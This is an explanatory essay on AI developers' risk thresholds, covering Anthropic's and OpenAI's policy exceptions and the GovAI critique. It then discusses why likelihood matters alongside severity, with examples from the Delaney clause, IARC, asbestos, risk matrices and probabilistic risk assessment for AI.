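Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI notes that this gave the company an incentive not to make that declaration. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company can act on that incentive without stating anything false.

In February 2026 Anthropic divided its policy into two lists. One contains commitments it makes whatever its competitors do, such as keeping at least the ASL-3 safeguards on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop states from stealing a model. The earlier policy had presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

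Anthropic blamed the change partly on the zone of ambiguity, which had weakened its case for joint action, and partly on a political climate hostile to regulation. It also argued that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest security level, meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers, as "currently not possible".

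Whether this collective-action argument works depends on what a pause would achieve. If competitors did not slow down, a pause would remove one company's models and leave most of the danger in place. But Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, think a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. They expect much less reaction to a report that admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies a release. They add that a company that sees collective action as the main problem should be pushing harder for regulation.

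Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The reports do need checking, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also found that a staff survey used in the section provided little evidence about the overall risk.

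Other critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise to pause. That promise had always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but only in a footnote. Many people understood the promise as binding, and according to GovAI Anthropic failed to correct them, so the complaint is fair even if the company stayed within the wording.

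A similar dispute followed the release of Opus 4. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether Anthropic had technically broken an earlier commitment or only changed it, since it had never determined that the model crossed the threshold. If, as a precaution, a company treats a model as though it had crossed the threshold, it applies the safeguards but can leave unclear whether its other commitments about a crossing also apply.

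Mowshowitz now takes such policies seriously but not literally. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way. He would still like them to honour thresholds that seem mistaken, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons not to count a particular crossing.

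OpenAI wrote its exception into the main text of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's old footnote because it applies only after a release, while the footnote also covered a competitor on course for one.

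To use the exception, though, OpenAI would have to judge a competitor's model. It already finds it hard to establish whether its own models have crossed a threshold, even though it can test them for weeks with the safeguards removed. It would know much less about the competitor's model and would have a commercial reason to conclude that the model was dangerous.

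## Recognising when likelihood has to come back in

Setting thresholds by severity alone avoids arguments over probability estimates that people don't trust. But it can also lead to banning harmless products, spending money on the wrong danger and overlooking harms that kill people every year.

### When almost anything could be a catastrophe

Suppose a rule forbids any activity that could kill more than 50 people. A ferry could sink, a school kitchen could poison pupils and a flu laboratory could let a virus escape, so the rule would forbid all three. If assessors struggle to name an activity that would pass, the rule needs a probability floor, a likelihood below which they can ignore an outcome.

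Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens a disaster so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the money. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That may be true of AI as a whole, but it doesn't help an assessor whose list of two hundred AI scenarios includes some absurd ones.

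*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) deals with absurd scenarios. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the expected losses cancel out. A ferry is a harder case because everyone knows how it could sink. Only an estimate of how often ferries sink can show that people should be allowed to sail on them.

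Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, explains why people demand such rules anyway. When an outcome frightens them, they think mostly about how bad it would be and little about how likely it is. In one experiment, people said what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. For a painful but not dangerous electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

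Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the question described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the same increase raised the average from $133 to $241. Both rises in payment were far less than tenfold. The second was proportionally smaller, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

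A rule against anything that might do serious harm is also contradictory, because forbidding something can do harm too. Genetically modified crops might damage an ecosystem, and banning them might deprive people of health benefits. Sunstein argues that such a rule seems to give clear guidance only when people look at one of the dangers and ignore how likely it is.

He makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability. It is then reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is a good argument for a harm threshold, but it stops applying once somebody has a usable estimate.

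### Cancer at any dose

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney clause, which barred any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose and however low the probability of harm. This was reasonable when scientists had no good way to estimate the risk from a small dose. But as instruments improved, chemists could detect carcinogens in ever smaller amounts, and the clause made no distinction between traces and larger amounts.

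In the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration tried to exempt very small risks under a matching clause for colourings. It approved two dyes after estimating that one gave users at most a 1-in-9-million lifetime chance of cancer and the other at most 1 in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no such exemptions, however small the risk.

A zero-risk rule can even increase the danger if it keeps a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market and farmers go on using an older, more harmful one. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure. For cancer, regulators have generally taken this to mean a lifetime risk of around one in a million.

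The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food, because the dye causes cancer in male rats. The agency acknowledged that the mechanism behind these cancers doesn't occur in people.

The best defence of the clause is that companies find it hard to lobby against a complete ban, and nobody loses much when a red dye is removed from sweets. The defence is much weaker for a preservative that prevents food poisoning.

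A related dispute concerns the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. IARC classifies substances and habits by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. In 2015 it put processed meat in its top group, which also contains tobacco smoking. At the time, IARC cited estimates that about 34,000 cancer deaths a year were attributable to diets high in processed meat and about a million to smoking.

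Critics argue that a classification that ignores dose alarms people about small risks. IARC's defenders reply that identifying a hazard is only the first step in assessing a risk, and that national regulators should complete the assessment because exposure differs between countries.

This division of labour can work. In July 2023 IARC classified the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. On the same day, a separate international committee kept the sweetener's acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult would need to drink roughly nine to fourteen cans of diet drink a day to exceed that limit. People who heard only the first announcement could easily have concluded that one can was dangerous.

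### Spending on the wrong danger

Suppose a government agency has enough money to deal with one of two hazards. Hazard A would kill 10,000 people and has a 1-in-10-million chance of happening each year. Hazard B would kill 20 people and happens about once in 50 years. The expected deaths are

A: 10,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.001 a year

B: 20 × 1/50 = 0.4 a year.

Hazard B kills 400 times as many people on average as hazard A, but only A exceeds a harm threshold of 50 deaths. An agency that follows the threshold will spend everything on A. Over 50 years it can expect to save 0.05 lives, when it could have expected to save 20 by spending the money on B.

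An agency should suspect this mistake if the dangers on its list have never happened and those it left out happen regularly. Very high costs per life saved are another sign. In 1991 a federal court struck down the EPA's ban on many asbestos products, partly for this reason. As Sunstein recounts, the EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save three lives over 13 years, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is more than three times the value the Department of Transportation put on a life in 2023.

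Koessler and colleagues likewise warn that AI capability thresholds that ignore likelihood can be too strict, and that companies may unknowingly set them at different levels of risk for different capabilities.

### When the tiny number is wrong

The strongest reply in favour of spending on A is that its probability may be wrong. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

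P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the estimate for A is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The yearly chance of A is then

(10⁻⁷ × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁵,

and the expected deaths rise from 0.001 to about 0.1 a year. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a mistake. B is still four times as deadly on average, so it should still come first if both hazards cost the same to remove. But the agency can no longer dismiss A, and if the chance of a mistake were 4 per cent, the two would be about equal.

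Assuming a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Some people feared that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance at less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk they had calculated.

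The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and people can only observe this from a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the mistake was harmless, but the laboratory did not know that when it switched the machine on.

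*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. A number that small mainly reflects the physicist's confidence in the theory.

This correction can be abused, since anyone can make a remote danger look serious by assuming a high enough chance of disaster if the estimate is wrong. For A, changing that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would bring the expected deaths back down to about 0.001 a year. Ord and colleagues admit that this chance is the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

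They suggest finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If it also has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and A's expected deaths fall to about 0.002 a year. The agency might therefore do best to spend a little on checking the estimate for A and the rest on preventing B.

### Deaths that never reach the threshold

Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, usually one or two at a time. A threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident would leave out practically all of them.

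AI could cause harm in the same way. Suppose hospitals use one model to decide which patients can go home, and its mistakes kill one patient in 100,000. If it assesses 30 million patients a year, its mistakes will kill 300 people, each in a separate incident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how such harms build up. Biased diagnoses accumulate as more people use a system, and if other hospitals adopt similar models, the same group of patients gets worse care there too.

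A threshold meant to prevent catastrophes can leave smaller accidents to other laws where those laws exist. Roads, for example, have speed limits, crash tests and compulsory insurance. The case for relying on other laws is weaker for a new technology that they don't yet cover. A regulator can check for a gap by adding up a year's deaths from one cause. If the total exceeds the threshold and no other rule applies, the regulator should set a limit on the yearly total as well.

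### Attackers who change route

Unlike a corroded pipe, an attacker can study a plant's safeguards and choose another route. US airports began screening all passengers in 1973, and hijackings fell. But Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) that other kinds of hostage-taking increased, which suggests that some terrorists had switched tactics. Counting only the hijackings prevented would have exaggerated the benefit of screening.

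The same thing could happen in the invented attack from earlier, in which an AI model raised the success rate for the technical work from 1 to 10 per cent and the number of successful attacks from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. Perfect safeguards on that model would prevent 0.18 attacks a year if the attackers had no other model to use. If they could switch to a free model that gave them a 6 per cent success rate, there would still be 0.12 attacks a year, and the safeguards would prevent only 0.08. If the free model were as good as the first, the safeguards would prevent none.

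The severity of the attack is the same in each case, so a harm threshold gives the same result. The developer needs to know how much its model adds to the risk from existing tools. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring this increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Comparing only with existing tools can give every developer an excuse to do nothing, so there is still a case for requiring safeguards on each capable model. But the comparison also shows where else to act. In the example, one group in five obtains the materials. If stricter checks on suppliers cut that to one in ten, attacks would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 a year even with no safeguards on any model. That is a larger reduction than perfect safeguards on the first model would achieve while the free one was available.

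### Adding a probability floor

The simplest way to bring likelihood back in is to ignore harms below a stated probability. In 1980 the US Supreme Court pushed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in this direction. The agency had argued that it could regulate benzene on a general finding that the substance causes cancer, but the Court required it to show a significant risk. According to Sunstein, the Court suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would be too small to justify regulation, while one in 1,000 might well be large enough, which left the agency to set a threshold within a million-fold range.

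A floor can hide a substantial risk if it applies to too small a unit. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Someone who makes 40,000 trips in a lifetime would have a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of them. One person might sensibly ignore a 1-in-500,000 risk of death, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will die. Assessors can also get any danger below a floor by dividing it into enough separate scenarios.

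The floor should therefore apply to the total risk from a source over a stated period, and the risk estimate should allow for mistakes. With a floor of 1 in a million per year, the agency would have ignored hazard A at its original estimate of 1 in 10 million. Allowing for a possible error raises that estimate to about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the floor.

### Limiting severity and likelihood together

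A floor treats a small accident and an enormous one alike. Regulators can instead set a maximum frequency for each size of accident, as Farmer's line did for reactors. A simple version is

maximum yearly frequency = 0.1/N,

where N is the number of deaths. An accident that kills 20 people may then happen at most once in 200 years, so hazard B, at once in 50 years, is unacceptable. One that kills 10,000 may happen at most once in 100,000 years. Hazard A easily passes at its original estimate, but the correction puts it almost exactly at the limit.

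Someone still has to choose the limit, and regulators choose very different ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths. The accepted probability ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a formula. This is a grid with severity bands along one side and likelihood bands along the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can rank hazards in the wrong order.

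Suppose assessors score severity and likelihood from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. They rate a hazard low if both scores are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above. A hazard with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 gets a low rating, and its risk (severity × likelihood) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.6 and likelihood 0.15 gets a medium rating, but its risk is only 0.09.

If likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity, every hazard the matrix rates as medium has a smaller risk than every hazard it rates as low. An organisation that used the matrix to choose between a low and a medium hazard would always choose wrongly, while a coin toss would be right half the time. The example is artificial, but worse accidents tend to be rarer, and Cox found that matrices perform worst under this condition. Even when likelihood does not fall as severity rises, typical matrices could correctly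 and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

Cox measures risk by multiplying severity and likelihood, and some people would object that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. They could give the large accident a higher severity score. But the matrix could still misrank hazards, because it puts different values in the same band.

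### Screening by severity, then estimating

Another option is to use severity to decide which dangers to study, and then estimate how likely those are. Wisakanto and colleagues do this by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, to AI. Assessors look for ways in which an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to other systems could lead to harm, and give priority to those that seem most severe. They then divide each scenario into steps, such as

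P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse).

Assessors place the result in one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, which run from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. They must also record their evidence and assumptions, so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

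Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands to avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the probabilities of several steps. Suppose the assessors can say only that each of the three probabilities lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The probability of harm could then be from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. For an event that would kill 10,000 people, that means between 0.01 and 10 expected deaths. The assessors couldn't tell whether this hazard was more or less dangerous than hazard B, with its 0.4 expected deaths a year, but they would at least know which step to investigate next.

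The method also inherits some of the weaknesses of risk matrices. Its summary gives the highest risk level for each group of scenarios, so that an average can't hide a severe one. But fifty moderate scenarios then look no worse than one, unless the reader also checks the separate count of scenarios. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, their workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and they left it to later studies to measure consistency between assessors.

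*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting AI systems by the chance that they cause a given amount of harm. In its example, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable. Where neither numbers nor scenarios work, assessors would set the tiers by capability.

The memo doesn't specify how wide the error bars can be before assessors should stop relying on numerical estimates. In its example, they would have to be fairly narrow. If an estimate of 2 per cent could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be between 0.7 and 6 per cent, a range that includes both the acceptable and the unacceptable level. Caputo and colleagues would handle such cases with a safety buffer that moves borderline systems into the higher tier. The buffer would be larger where measurements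 are poorer and the possible harm is greater.

Numerical estimates will probably work best for cyberattacks, because there are records of past incidents and AI is likely to cause small attacks before large ones. Loss of control is much harder to quantify, because the possible outcomes vary so much that even their severity is difficult to estimate.

Screening can save a lot of work, but the initial threshold has to be low. A screen set at ten deaths would have kept hazard B in, but one set at 50 would have removed it before anyone asked how often it happened.

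### When severity alone is enough

A person setting a threshold can leave likelihood out if all of the following are true:

- Someone can describe, step by step, a plausible way for the harm to happen.
- Nobody has an estimate of its likelihood that is good enough to change the decision.
- The safeguards would be worth their cost even at the lowest likelihood that well-informed people find credible.
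- Paying for them won't take money or staff away from a more common danger.
- Other rules cover smaller accidents and harms that add up over time.
- If the harm would be deliberate, attackers have no easy way around the safeguards.
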